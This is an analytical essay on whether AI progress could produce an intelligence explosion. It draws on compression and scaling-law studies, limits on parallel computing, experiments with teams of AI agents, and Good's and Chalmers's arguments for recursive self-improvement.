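Here q(x) is the probability that program q assigns to the data x, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Because the sum includes every program, S(x) can't be smaller than any single term, so Solomonoff's predictor encodes the data using at most ℓ(q) more bits than program q, however long the data. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the weather as well as anything can, Solomonoff's predictor uses at most 1,000 more bits in total, even over a million years of records.

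Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same weighting to define intelligence itself. They take it to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and measure it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect to collect in μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ. A machine that plays superb chess but can do nothing else scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's predictor with a search through every possible course of action, gets the highest score.

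This definition gives compression a large but limited role. An agent needs good predictions to know what its actions will lead to, but it also needs a reward and a way to plan, and prediction supplies neither. Hochberg's theory adds both to information processing. A perfect predictor that never used its predictions to choose an action would score no better than an agent acting at random.

### Whether better compressors are abler

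No one can compute K or Υ, so the evidence comes from ordinary language models. Delétang, Hutter and colleagues compressed one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image fragments and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and sound. The small model had trained only on Wikipedia.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
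|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small model (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The abstract reports even better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. Chinchilla beats the specialized formats on either set of figures, which is remarkable for a model trained mainly on text. The small model made images and speech more than twice as large, whereas Chinchilla picked up their regularities from the data it was compressing.

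Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% is probably lower than it would be on unfamiliar text. The figures also exclude the size of the model, which is needed to decompress the files. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so counting it makes the compressed version of a one-gigabyte file about 140 times as large as the original. The results show that a large model can find regularities in unfamiliar kinds of data, but not that it can do anything useful with those regularities.

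Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested that connection in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* by giving 31 publicly available models 12 tests of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode roughly 100 million characters of text from each area. They used recent text to reduce the risk that the models had trained on it. Average test scores rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area. A typical model was 3.1 percentage points from the line.

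The relation depended on how well the text matched the test, and it became much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages. They also left one family of models out of the mathematics fit because those models had apparently seen some of the test questions in training. More importantly, the models differed in size, training data and computation. A model with more of all three will usually compress better and score better, so the correlation can't show that one causes the other. Compression is still a good indicator of ability among models of this kind.

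In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) later found a relation of a different shape. They first put newer coding models through the earlier procedure, which had used only Python exercises, and found no clear correlation. They therefore assembled nine sets of tests in several programming languages, covering writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. For the compression test, they collected code from projects that appeared on the software site GitHub between May and November 2024. They also briefly trained each model on the expected answer format so that it wouldn't lose marks for presentation.

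This time the logarithm of the score followed a straight line, with a correlation of −0.956. Equal savings in bits multiplied the score by equal factors instead of adding equal numbers of points. The average error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line through the scores themselves, but the two errors are on different scales, so their ratio means little. The fit was worse for individual tasks, and poor for the database language SQL. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was a short piece of this curve, which is plausible because any short piece of a smooth curve looks straight. Their curve can't continue forever either, because scores can't exceed 100%.

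### The cost of a lower loss

In the experiments on Wikipedia text, the version of Chinchilla with one billion parameters reached 11.3%, and the version with 70 billion reached 8.3%. A formula that DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted to more than 400 training runs in 2022 describes this pattern:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The letters have these meanings only in this formula:

- L is the loss, in nats per token.
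- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in its training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data.
- A and a set how large the penalty for a finite model is, and how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for finite data.

The original fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a penalty of 0.084 for finite size and 0.163 for finite data, so its predicted loss is about 1.94. Only 0.247 of that, or 13%, is reducible.

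A developer can halve the reducible part by halving both penalties, which takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters and 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many training tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the compute rises by a factor of 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 0.247 | 1.94 |
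| 91 times as much | 0.123 | 1.81 |
| 8,300 times as much | 0.062 | 1.75 |
| 760,000 times as much | 0.031 | 1.72 |

The exact multiple is uncertain. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from Hoffmann's charts and found that other values fitted better. Their exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, reduce the compute needed to halve the loss above the floor to about 49 times the original amount. Their fit also raises the floor to 1.82, so Chinchilla's loss could fall by only about 0.16 more. Small changes in the fit greatly change how much improvement remains possible, and all of these figures depend on extrapolating to a floor that no model has reached.

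A lack of data can also limit how far the loss falls. With Chinchilla's data and an infinitely large model, the original formula still leaves a penalty of 0.163, about two thirds of Chinchilla's reducible loss. Developers can raise D only as long as they can find or produce more useful text.

None of this produces a sudden acceleration. Suppose the amount of compute that a fixed budget buys rises fourfold every year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' conservative estimate of falling costs. A 91-fold increase, which halves the reducible loss, then takes about 3.3 years. Each further halving takes just as long and saves half as many bits as the one before. Even if compute grew hyperbolically and became infinite at some date, the loss would reach E on that date and could fall no further, so a singularity in the loss is impossible.

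Even if equal reductions in loss multiply test scores by equal factors, as in Xuyang and colleagues' tests, scores can grow only by a limited factor, because the loss can fall by only a limited number of bits before it reaches its floor. Ability could become infinite only if it grew without bound as the loss approached that floor.

### Four ceilings

The floor E is an estimate of the entropy of the text, which is the average loss, in nats per token, of a perfect predictor. For example, nobody can infer from the opening of a novel which surname the author will pick for the postman. But the floor depends on the information available to the predictor. A predictor given the author's notes might be able to predict the surname, so more context can lower the entropy even though more training can't.

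Entropy estimates also indicate how well people predict text. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess English text letter by letter. From their guesses he estimated that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Chinchilla's 8.3% on Wikipedia comes to about 0.66 bits per character. The comparison favors Chinchilla, because the Wikipedia file is full of repetitive formatting codes and Chinchilla had probably seen much of the text before. Still, it suggests that machines had matched or passed people at predicting text by 2022. Those machines were not superhuman in general, so passing the human level of compression is evidently not enough to produce superhuman ability in everything else.

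The next limit is logical, because no program can calculate K(x) for every string x. If one could, a few more lines of code would let it go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is greater than a million bits. The complete program might be only ten thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. A researcher can keep finding shorter descriptions of the same data but in general can't prove that the latest is the shortest. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI depend on the same kind of search, so no computer can run them exactly. In practice, this limit matters less than the amount of computation the search needs, because the number of candidate programs doubles with every extra bit of length.

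A third ceiling comes from Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, Υ, which lies between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible value. *Can Intelligence Explode?* concedes that, taken at face value, this rules out an intelligence explosion. Hutter illustrates the point with a world containing only tic-tac-toe. Perfect play is easy to learn, and after that more speed doesn't make a player more intelligent. In chess, perfect play is out of reach, so players can keep getting closer to it.

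Hutter then shows how easily a change of scale can create a singularity. Suppose a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily from 0 to 1 as time t goes from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning perfect play. There is no singularity on this scale, but if we measure the same program by 1/(1 − I), its score rises from 10 at t = 0.9 to 1,000 at t = 0.999, and to infinity at t = 1. Hutter finds the first scale more natural, since a program at 0.501 seems only slightly better than one at 0.5.

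The loss can be rescaled in the same way. If ability were 1/(L − E), where L is the loss and E is its floor, ability would grow without limit as the loss approached the floor. But with Hoffmann's exponents, ability would double only with each 91-fold increase in compute, so exponential growth in compute would produce exponential growth in ability at less than a sixth of the rate. Even on this generous scale, a singularity would require compute to grow hyperbolically, so the explosion would have to come from whatever was producing the compute.

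The fourth possible limit comes from Paul Rosenbloom, who questions how much room intelligence has to improve. In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* he treats intelligence as an approximation to an ideal. In its simplest version, the ideal is an agent that always chooses the best action given what it senses, remembers and wants. More demanding versions add lifelong learning and the broad range of human abilities. A superhuman machine approximates the ideal better than people do. In his "intelligence singularity", each generation of machines designs a better one, and the percentage improvement never falls.

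The number of possible generations depends on how close people already are to the ideal. If people are halfway there and every generation improves by 10%, the machines reach the ideal after about seven generations. If people have covered a hundredth of the distance, it takes about 48, and if they have covered a millionth, it takes about 145. Growth must stop in every case, but seven generations might be a modest step, while 145 would transform the world. Neither Rosenbloom nor Hutter has a way to measure how close people are. Rosenbloom suspects that the number of generations is small. Hutter believes that people are far from the ideal but admits that he can't rule out the opposite.

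### Small gains near the floor

Small improvements in a score can have large consequences even when the score is close to its maximum. *Can Intelligence Explode?* points out that, in a society of agents near the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power. Hutter compares this to races won by a fraction of a second, though he calls the analogy weak. Reliability gives a firmer example. A machine that gets 99% of its steps right completes a thousand-step task without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. Raising its accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, lets it succeed more than a third of the time.

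Something similar could be true of the loss. Most tokens in a text are either fairly easy or impossible to predict, and few depend on difficult reasoning. Suppose that one token in a thousand does, and that a better model raises the probability of the right token from 1/16 to 1/2. This saves three bits on that token, or 0.003 bits per token on average. Hoffmann's floor is about 2.4 bits per token, so the improvement would be almost invisible in the loss, even though the model now makes the inference half the time instead of usually missing it.

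Xuyang and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that models that already compress code well gain more points from a further small saving than weaker models do. They explain that weak models lack the knowledge to solve the problems, so a slightly lower loss does little for them. But their models had at most 70 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues close to the floor. The argument is also a problem for anyone who relies on scaling. If difficult reasoning makes up so little of the loss, training puts only weak pressure on models to improve at it, and developers can't use the loss curve to predict when it will arrive.

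The entropy of human text is also different from the ability of the people who wrote it. A web page might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to multiply the primes, which is easy, but a model has to factor each number to predict the page well, which is very hard. In principle, then, perfect prediction of human writing would take far more than human ability. But an ordinary training run can fail to learn such skills and end with only a slightly higher loss.

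### Learning from results instead of text

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a reward if it works, and becomes more likely to repeat what succeeded, so it doesn't need to imitate anyone. A perfect predictor of human chess games would blunder as often as humans do. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead learned from the rules and from games against itself, so the records of human games didn't limit it, and it came to play better than any human. Developers train language models in a similar way on mathematical proofs and computer code, because a program can check whether the answer is right.

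This weakens the argument from the loss formula considerably. E is a property of a collection of text and does not measure how well a machine can prove theorems. Huang and colleagues studied only models that had not yet been fine-tuned to answer requests, partly because fine-tuned models are no longer general-purpose compressors. Fine-tuning may make a model worse at predicting ordinary web pages but better at solving problems, so its loss on those pages would be a poor measure of its ability.

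But reinforcement learning has the same limits as repeated sampling. The model must succeed sometimes to learn, so it usually needs good initial training on human text, and telling success from failure is easy in chess but hard in medicine. Every task also has its own ceiling. The system soon has nothing left to learn in tic-tac-toe, while no such point is in sight in mathematics. The reply therefore removes one reason to expect machines to level off near the human level, but it doesn't give a reason to expect improvements to accelerate.

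### Where new concepts come from

*AGI as Second Being* objects that compression depends on concepts it can't supply. It says that a genuinely new category must be missing from the earlier framework, and that there must be a reason why it organizes experience better. In one of its examples, from the psychologist Jean Piaget, a young child who sees water poured from a short cup into a tall one may think there is now more water. More observations of the same kind won't necessarily help, because the child equates quantity with height. The child changes their mind by acquiring a new concept, that the volume stays the same.

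Wolff's system gives some support to the objection. Its core has no concept of number, and the system can't count or add unless somebody supplies the axioms of arithmetic. Wolff regards starting without such concepts as an advantage because it keeps old assumptions out, but someone still had to think of the axioms.

The usual reply, that a new concept shortens the description, holds only if there are enough observations. The method Delétang and colleagues used to count the size of their models applies equally well to scientific theories. The total length of a description is the length of the theory plus the length of whatever the theory fails to predict. Suppose an old theory takes 100 bits to state and leaves 10 bits of error in every observation. A new one takes 500 bits, because it has to define an unfamiliar concept, but leaves only 2 bits of error per observation. With ten observations,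 the old theory gives the shorter description, at 200 bits against 520. The two are equal at 50 observations, and at a thousand the new theory gives the shorter description, at 2,500 bits against 10,100. This satisfies both conditions in *AGI as Second Being*, since the concept is new and is adopted because it shortens the description.

Solomonoff's predictor goes further and requires almost no assumptions. Its sum already includes every concept that a program can express, and each concept gains influence as evidence for it accumulates. But the predictor has to consider all programs at once, which no real machine can do. A real machine has to search for the new theory, and may have to pass through worse theories first. Copernicus put the sun at the centre but kept circular orbits, and his system predicted the planets little better than Ptolemy's. The large gains in compression came decades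 later, with Kepler's ellipses. A method that accepted only immediate improvements might have kept adding circles to Ptolemy's system.

The loss formula describes how prediction improves when developers enlarge a model and its data, but it gives no estimate of how long a machine would need to find a theory that nobody has written down.

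## Integration across parts, processors and agents

Kepler found his ellipses in observations that the astronomer Tycho Brahe had spent decades collecting. Brahe had the data and Kepler had the mathematics, and the discovery needed both. Integration can therefore add something that processing and compression don't: parts that each hold a piece of the answer can solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. But the parts have to exchange what they know and wait for each other, which takes more time and material as their number grows. (Integrated information theory, despite its name, concerns consciousness and does not measure problem-solving ability.)

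### Wiring a larger brain

In larger primate brains, long-distance connections take up a larger share of the volume. Hofman reports that grey matter, which contains the neurons and their local connections, grows almost in proportion to brain volume. White matter, which carries the long-distance connections, grows as the 1.24th power of brain volume, so doubling the size of a brain multiplies its white matter by about 2.4. The human cerebrum has three times as many processing units as a rhesus monkey's, but six times as many long-distance fibres. In a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, about twice the human size, white matter would fill roughly half the volume.

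Longer distances also mean longer delays. The fastest fibres carry a signal across the cortex in one to five milliseconds, but they are thick and insulated, so they take up space and push everything else further apart. Thinner fibres take up less space but are slower. Hofman expects large brains to respond by specializing, with each region doing more work locally. He suggests this may be why language is handled mainly in one hemisphere. Specialization saves wiring but reduces integration somewhat.

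Hofman also cites a model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues in which the human brain performs 20–30% below the best a neuron-based design could achieve. The optimum is at about twice the present volume, so doubling the brain would improve its processing by only 25–43%. Heat and energy, by contrast, would probably not limit the brain's size until it reached at least ten times its present volume.

Machines can grow larger than brains because their signals travel much faster. In a millisecond, light covers about 200 kilometres of glass fibre, so the two ends of a computer that wide could exchange messages about as quickly as the two sides of a brain. If the computer thought a million times faster than a brain, the equivalent distance would be only 20 centimetres.

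### The part of a job that nobody can split

Even short distances don't help a processor that has nothing to do until another one finishes. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, published the argument that became known as Amdahl's law. If P is the share of a job that processors can divide among themselves, and N is the number of processors, then

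speed-up = 1/((1 − P) + P/N)

Suppose a job takes one processor ten hours, and one of those hours is work that can't be split among processors. Ten processors finish in 1.9 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast. A hundred finish in 1.09 hours, and a thousand in an hour and 32 seconds, which is 9.9 times as fast. Going from 100 to 1,000 processors saves less than five minutes, and no number of processors can make the job more than ten times as fast.

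Amdahl himself expected less than that. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that about 40% of the instructions in the programs of his day were inherently sequential. He thought programmers might cut this share in half but would probably never cut it by two-thirds, and concluded that parallel computing could make programs at most five to seven times as fast.

Thousands of chips now train a single AI model together, so the estimate looks far too pessimistic. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the job stays the same size, whereas people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If a thousand processors work for an hour and only six minutes of it go on serial work, they do 900 hours' worth of computing in the other 54 minutes. The extra processors let a developer train a much larger model in the same time, but they can't train a given model in less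 time than its serial part takes. Model size and training time both matter for an intelligence explosion, because each new system has to be better than the last and arrive sooner.

### Chains of dependent steps

How much of a job is serial depends partly on the problem. A single processor needs 1,023 consecutive steps to add up 1,024 numbers, but 512 processors can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then repeatedly adding the results in pairs. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many important problems have no such shortcut, including mathematical reasoning, sequential decisions and the simulation of physical systems. They propose that progress on these problems requires more consecutive steps as well as more parallel hardware.

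One example is Rule 110, a pattern of black and white cells that grows row by row. Eight rules determine the colour of each cell from three cells in the row above. A million processors can fill in a million cells of one row at the same time, but they need that row before they can start on the next. As far as anyone knows, they can only find the colour of a cell a million rows down by working through the rows in order.

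Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a network of reasonable size can solve it in a number of layers that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some tractable problems are not parallel, though nobody has proved it. If any are not, Rule 110 is one of them. The hypothesis also concerns only exact answers to the hardest cases of a problem. Many cases may be easy, and an approximation is often good enough. Weather forecasters, for example, don't follow every molecule of air.

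A standard language model sends each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can perform before it produces an answer. A chain of thought removes this limit. Liu and colleagues cite tests on four sets of mathematics problems in which one long chain of thought consistently beat a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. In another experiment, doubling the number of layers in a network that controlled a simulated humanoid body helped more than making the layers 16 times as wide. Both results fit the hypothesis, although a majority vote is a fairly crude way to combine parallel attempts. A system that checked the attempts against each other and built on the best might come closer to matching one long chain.

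If the hypothesis is right, adding processors can't fully replace making them faster. The time to complete a proof with a thousand sequential steps depends on how long each step takes, however many machines are available.

### Collective superintelligence

A group of people can still do much that no member could do alone. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists aggregation as one reason and gives the example of a large accounting firm, which gets through more work than any one person. Nick Bostrom extends this idea to collective superintelligence. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* quotes his definition, a system of many smaller intellects that "vastly outstrips" any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Existing companies and scientific communities don't qualify, because Bostrom measures against the best that exists in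 the early 21st century. A collective superintelligence is particularly good at tasks that divide into parallel parts, as *Superintelligence 5* explains, so the limits on parallel computing apply to it directly.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and argue that all intelligence of this kind is collective. They reject the idea of a single mind improving itself until it resembles a god. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit, first through larger primate groups, then through language, and later through writing, law and bureaucracy. For example, Sumerian grain accounting could work without the scribe understanding the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide a task among the copies and combine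 the results.

They find the same pattern inside individual models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate in their chains of thought, with different perspectives that question and correct each other. Amplifying this back-and-forth made the models more accurate, and training that rewarded only correct answers made it more common.

This evidence supports the value of disagreement, but it doesn't show that many agents are better than one. Each voice in a single chain of thought can refer to everything the others have written, while separate agents have to summarize what they know in messages and lose some of it. Evans and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" to mean a transition to a new kind of collective, which they believe has already begun. Such a transition could make a society much more capable without speeding up further improvements.

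### Teams of AI agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether AI agents do better in teams. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a search engine. They compared single agents with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers together without comparing them.
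- Centralized teams had an orchestrator, an agent that divided up the work and checked the results.
- Decentralized teams debated among themselves.
- Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let the members talk to each other.

This came to 260 configurations across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same total token budget. The table gives the average success rate of single agents and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

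| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously. Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess its operations, while the orchestrator combines their findings. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and builds it. A team split these steps among three agents, although only the third had anything useful to do, and the team used much of its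 budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, teams will lose their advantage on any given task as models improve, although better models will also attempt harder tasks, where their success rate starts low. The threshold is only a rough guide. On office tasks, teams of debating agents outperformed a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and the statistical model behind the threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it.

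Kim and colleagues also estimate that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. When measured by the share of tasks that fail, the amplification is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

Larger teams also spent more of their effort on coordination. The number of turns the agents took grew roughly as team size to the power of 1.72, so doubling a team more than tripled the turns. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that a team of ten would need about 157 turns, compared with seven for a single agent. They argue that with a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for its own reasoning. In a separate test with up to nine agents, the older model Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best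 at a smaller size.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for teams of agents that build web applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, which argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Token use per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, so beyond that size total use grew faster than the team. A customer in a hurry might accept the extra token use if the larger team finished sooner.

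The equal budgets in Kim and colleagues' study raise the same issue. They make the comparison fair, but teams appeal largely because they can use far more computation than a single agent could in the time available. The strongest models in the study date from 2025, and nobody in it tried organizing thousands of agents. Evans and colleagues could fairly reply that a crowd of people without institutions would also do badly, and that their proposal depends on giving agents roles, hierarchies and rules for disagreement. The web search results support them, since independent agents did 35% worse than a single agent and debating teams did 9% better. But no form of organization helped the Minecraft teams, because their task could not be divided.

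### Keeping up with colleagues

Human research communities are much larger than these teams, and their members spend much of their time learning what others have found. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models such a community mathematically. Each of N researchers has reached a step on a single line of knowledge and acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. Researchers who innovate move forward one step, and those who assimilate copy a colleague who is further ahead.

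In the more favourable version, everyone knows who is ahead. Researchers at the front innovate, and everyone else catches up with them. When one researcher has just taken the lead, the chance that the next person to act is at the front is 1 in N. If it is someone else, that person catches up, and the chance rises to 2 in N, then to 3 in N, and so on. The same arithmetic explains why surprisingly few people need to be in a room before two of them share a birthday. On average, it takes about √(πN/2) actions before the front moves. The whole community performs N actions per unit of time, so

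speed of the front ≈ √(2N/π)

A hundred researchers advance about 8 steps per unit of time, and 10,000 advance about 80. Innovations make up 8% of all actions in the smaller community and only 0.8% in the larger one, and the remaining actions are spent catching up. (These percentages are the speed divided by N, the number of researchers. The formula that Nunn and colleagues print for this share is too large by a factor of √2.)

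In the less favourable version, nobody knows who is ahead. Researchers innovate a fixed share of the time and otherwise pick a random colleague to learn from, which only helps if the colleague happens to know more. The community's speed now has a ceiling, however large it grows. According to Nunn and colleagues' formula, this ceiling is highest, at 1.44 steps per unit of time, when researchers spend 72% of their time innovating. For a community of two, the best share is about 95%, so larger communities should spend more time learning from colleagues. A lone researcher who only innovates advances one step per unit of time, so even unlimited colleagues would raise the speed by less than half.

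Unlike knowledge in the model, real knowledge branches, so a large community can spread out over many questions instead of crowding onto one. Learning a result also usually takes less time than discovering it, whereas in the model each takes a single action. Still, Nunn and colleagues point to some evidence that the pattern is real. Johan Chu and James Evans (also one of the three proponents of a social intelligence explosion) found that large scientific fields progress more slowly per researcher than small ones, even when the fields are equally mature. Growth models of research often reduce losses like these to a single parameter for the returns to added labour.

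### What machines can share

AI systems could avoid much of this burden. A human researcher needs decades of upbringing and education, whereas a copy of a trained model starts with everything the original had learned. All instances of a model use the same parameters, so anything developers train into those parameters reaches every instance at once. Instances can also read each other's notes within seconds. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might eventually exchange their internal states without first putting them into words.

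These advantages have limits. An instance's discoveries during a task don't change the weights, so other instances learn them only by reading about them or if developers retrain the model. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, compared with 70% for three copies that always agree. In a small trial by Kim and colleagues, mixing different models to address this problem raised performance by only two percentage points in debating teams, and in centralized teams it lowered performance by about 13 points compared with using the strong model throughout.

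Easy sharing of results matters to the claim about a singularity because it determines how much extra progress a developer gets from extra copies. Nunn and colleagues' model can illustrate this if we also assume that every step forward lets the community grow by 1%. The table starts with 100 researchers and includes an ideal case in which everyone learns each result immediately and without effort.

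| How results spread | Steps per unit of time at the start | Time until the community doubles | Time until it becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| By copying whoever is ahead | 8 | 7.4 | 25 |
| By copying random colleagues | at most 1.44 | at least 48 | never |

The overhead of assimilation in the second row delays the singularity in the model by a factor of 25 but doesn't prevent it, because a larger community still makes faster progress. In the third row, extra researchers soon add almost nothing to the speed of progress, so growth is exponential at best. An advocate of the claim therefore has to show only that larger groups of machines keep making faster progress, not that they can share everything without overhead. The 1% assumption is harder to defend, because research progress adds machine researchers only if there is enough compute to run them.

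## From superhuman ability to accelerating improvement

Research speeds up if each advance produces more or better researchers. The best-known argument for expecting this of machines is in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), written in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

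A machine that was only faster than people would not meet this definition. Good wrote that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people had it in imagination. A machine that met the definition would be a better designer than people, but the definition does not settle how much better its successors would be or how long they would take to build. The improvements might shrink with each generation, and progress could stall even though every machine was better than the last. *Against the singularity hypothesis* also treats accelerated growth as a separate part of the hypothesis.

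### Three premises

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
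3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise has an exception for what he calls defeaters: disasters, shortages or decisions that keep a system from using its ability to create other systems. He thinks the most likely defeater is that people or machines will decide not to continue.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise relies on extendible methods, meaning methods that engineers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is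 no more intelligent. Programming and machine learning do seem extendible.

Scaling the components helps the argument most here. The loss formula describes an extendible method because it gives the improvement a developer can expect from a larger model and more data. Scaling might even take machines from AI+ to AI++ with people directing every step. The conclusion that there will be AI++ would then be true without an intelligence explosion.

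### The proportionality thesis

The third premise repeats Good's reasoning over many generations. Suppose the first AI+ system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and each system can create a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example, the series reaches that level in 49 generations.

To keep the series going, he needs what he calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. It would fail if intelligence had an upper limit not far above the human level, if more intelligent systems weren't better designers, or if returns diminished. For example, if a gain of 10% led to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

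Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible because small differences in design ability can have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But this example compares two designers facing the same problem, whereas the thesis is about a succession of designers, each of whom starts where the last one stopped and may face a harder problem.

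In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his article and said he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a full singularity might largely depend on it. One commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, had objected that ever-smaller improvements approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions required a minimum improvement in every generation. They do, but that leaves open whether such generations will exist.

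His reply also includes a parody from a teacher in a Berkeley audience, in which a teacher better than all existing ones could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion." Chalmers says the argument is worth taking seriously as an exercise, but doubts that a teacher who is 10% better can make pupils 10% better at teaching. Designing machines may well be different, but Good's argument has the same form and contains no premise that accounts for the difference.

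The argument doesn't need a single measure of general intelligence. Chalmers restates it with any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another ability that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. This version makes it clearer that the argument needs more than evidence that machines can surpass humans at processing and prediction. Faster processing or better prediction amplifies itself only if it also makes a machine better at producing further gains of the same kind.

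Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If each of the 49 generations takes a year, reaching AI++ takes 49 years, with intelligence growing by 10% a year. Chalmers gets "soon after" by adding the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the brain. Faster hardware shortens every generation, but unless the hardware keeps getting faster, it shortens them all by the same factor. Superintelligence could then arrive within months, with intelligence still growing exponentially.

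### A growth equation for research

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) used a few lines of calculus to model this improvement over time. He assumed that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing speed by a constant factor. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computing speed grows exponentially, as it had under Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, computing speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

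Moravec thought the assumption about V was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. If speed was only proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential and there was no singularity. If the number of computers and the power of each one both grew in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rose with the square of knowledge, and the singularity returned. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends on how strongly progress speeds up further progress.

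Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation that separates two influences on this feedback:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

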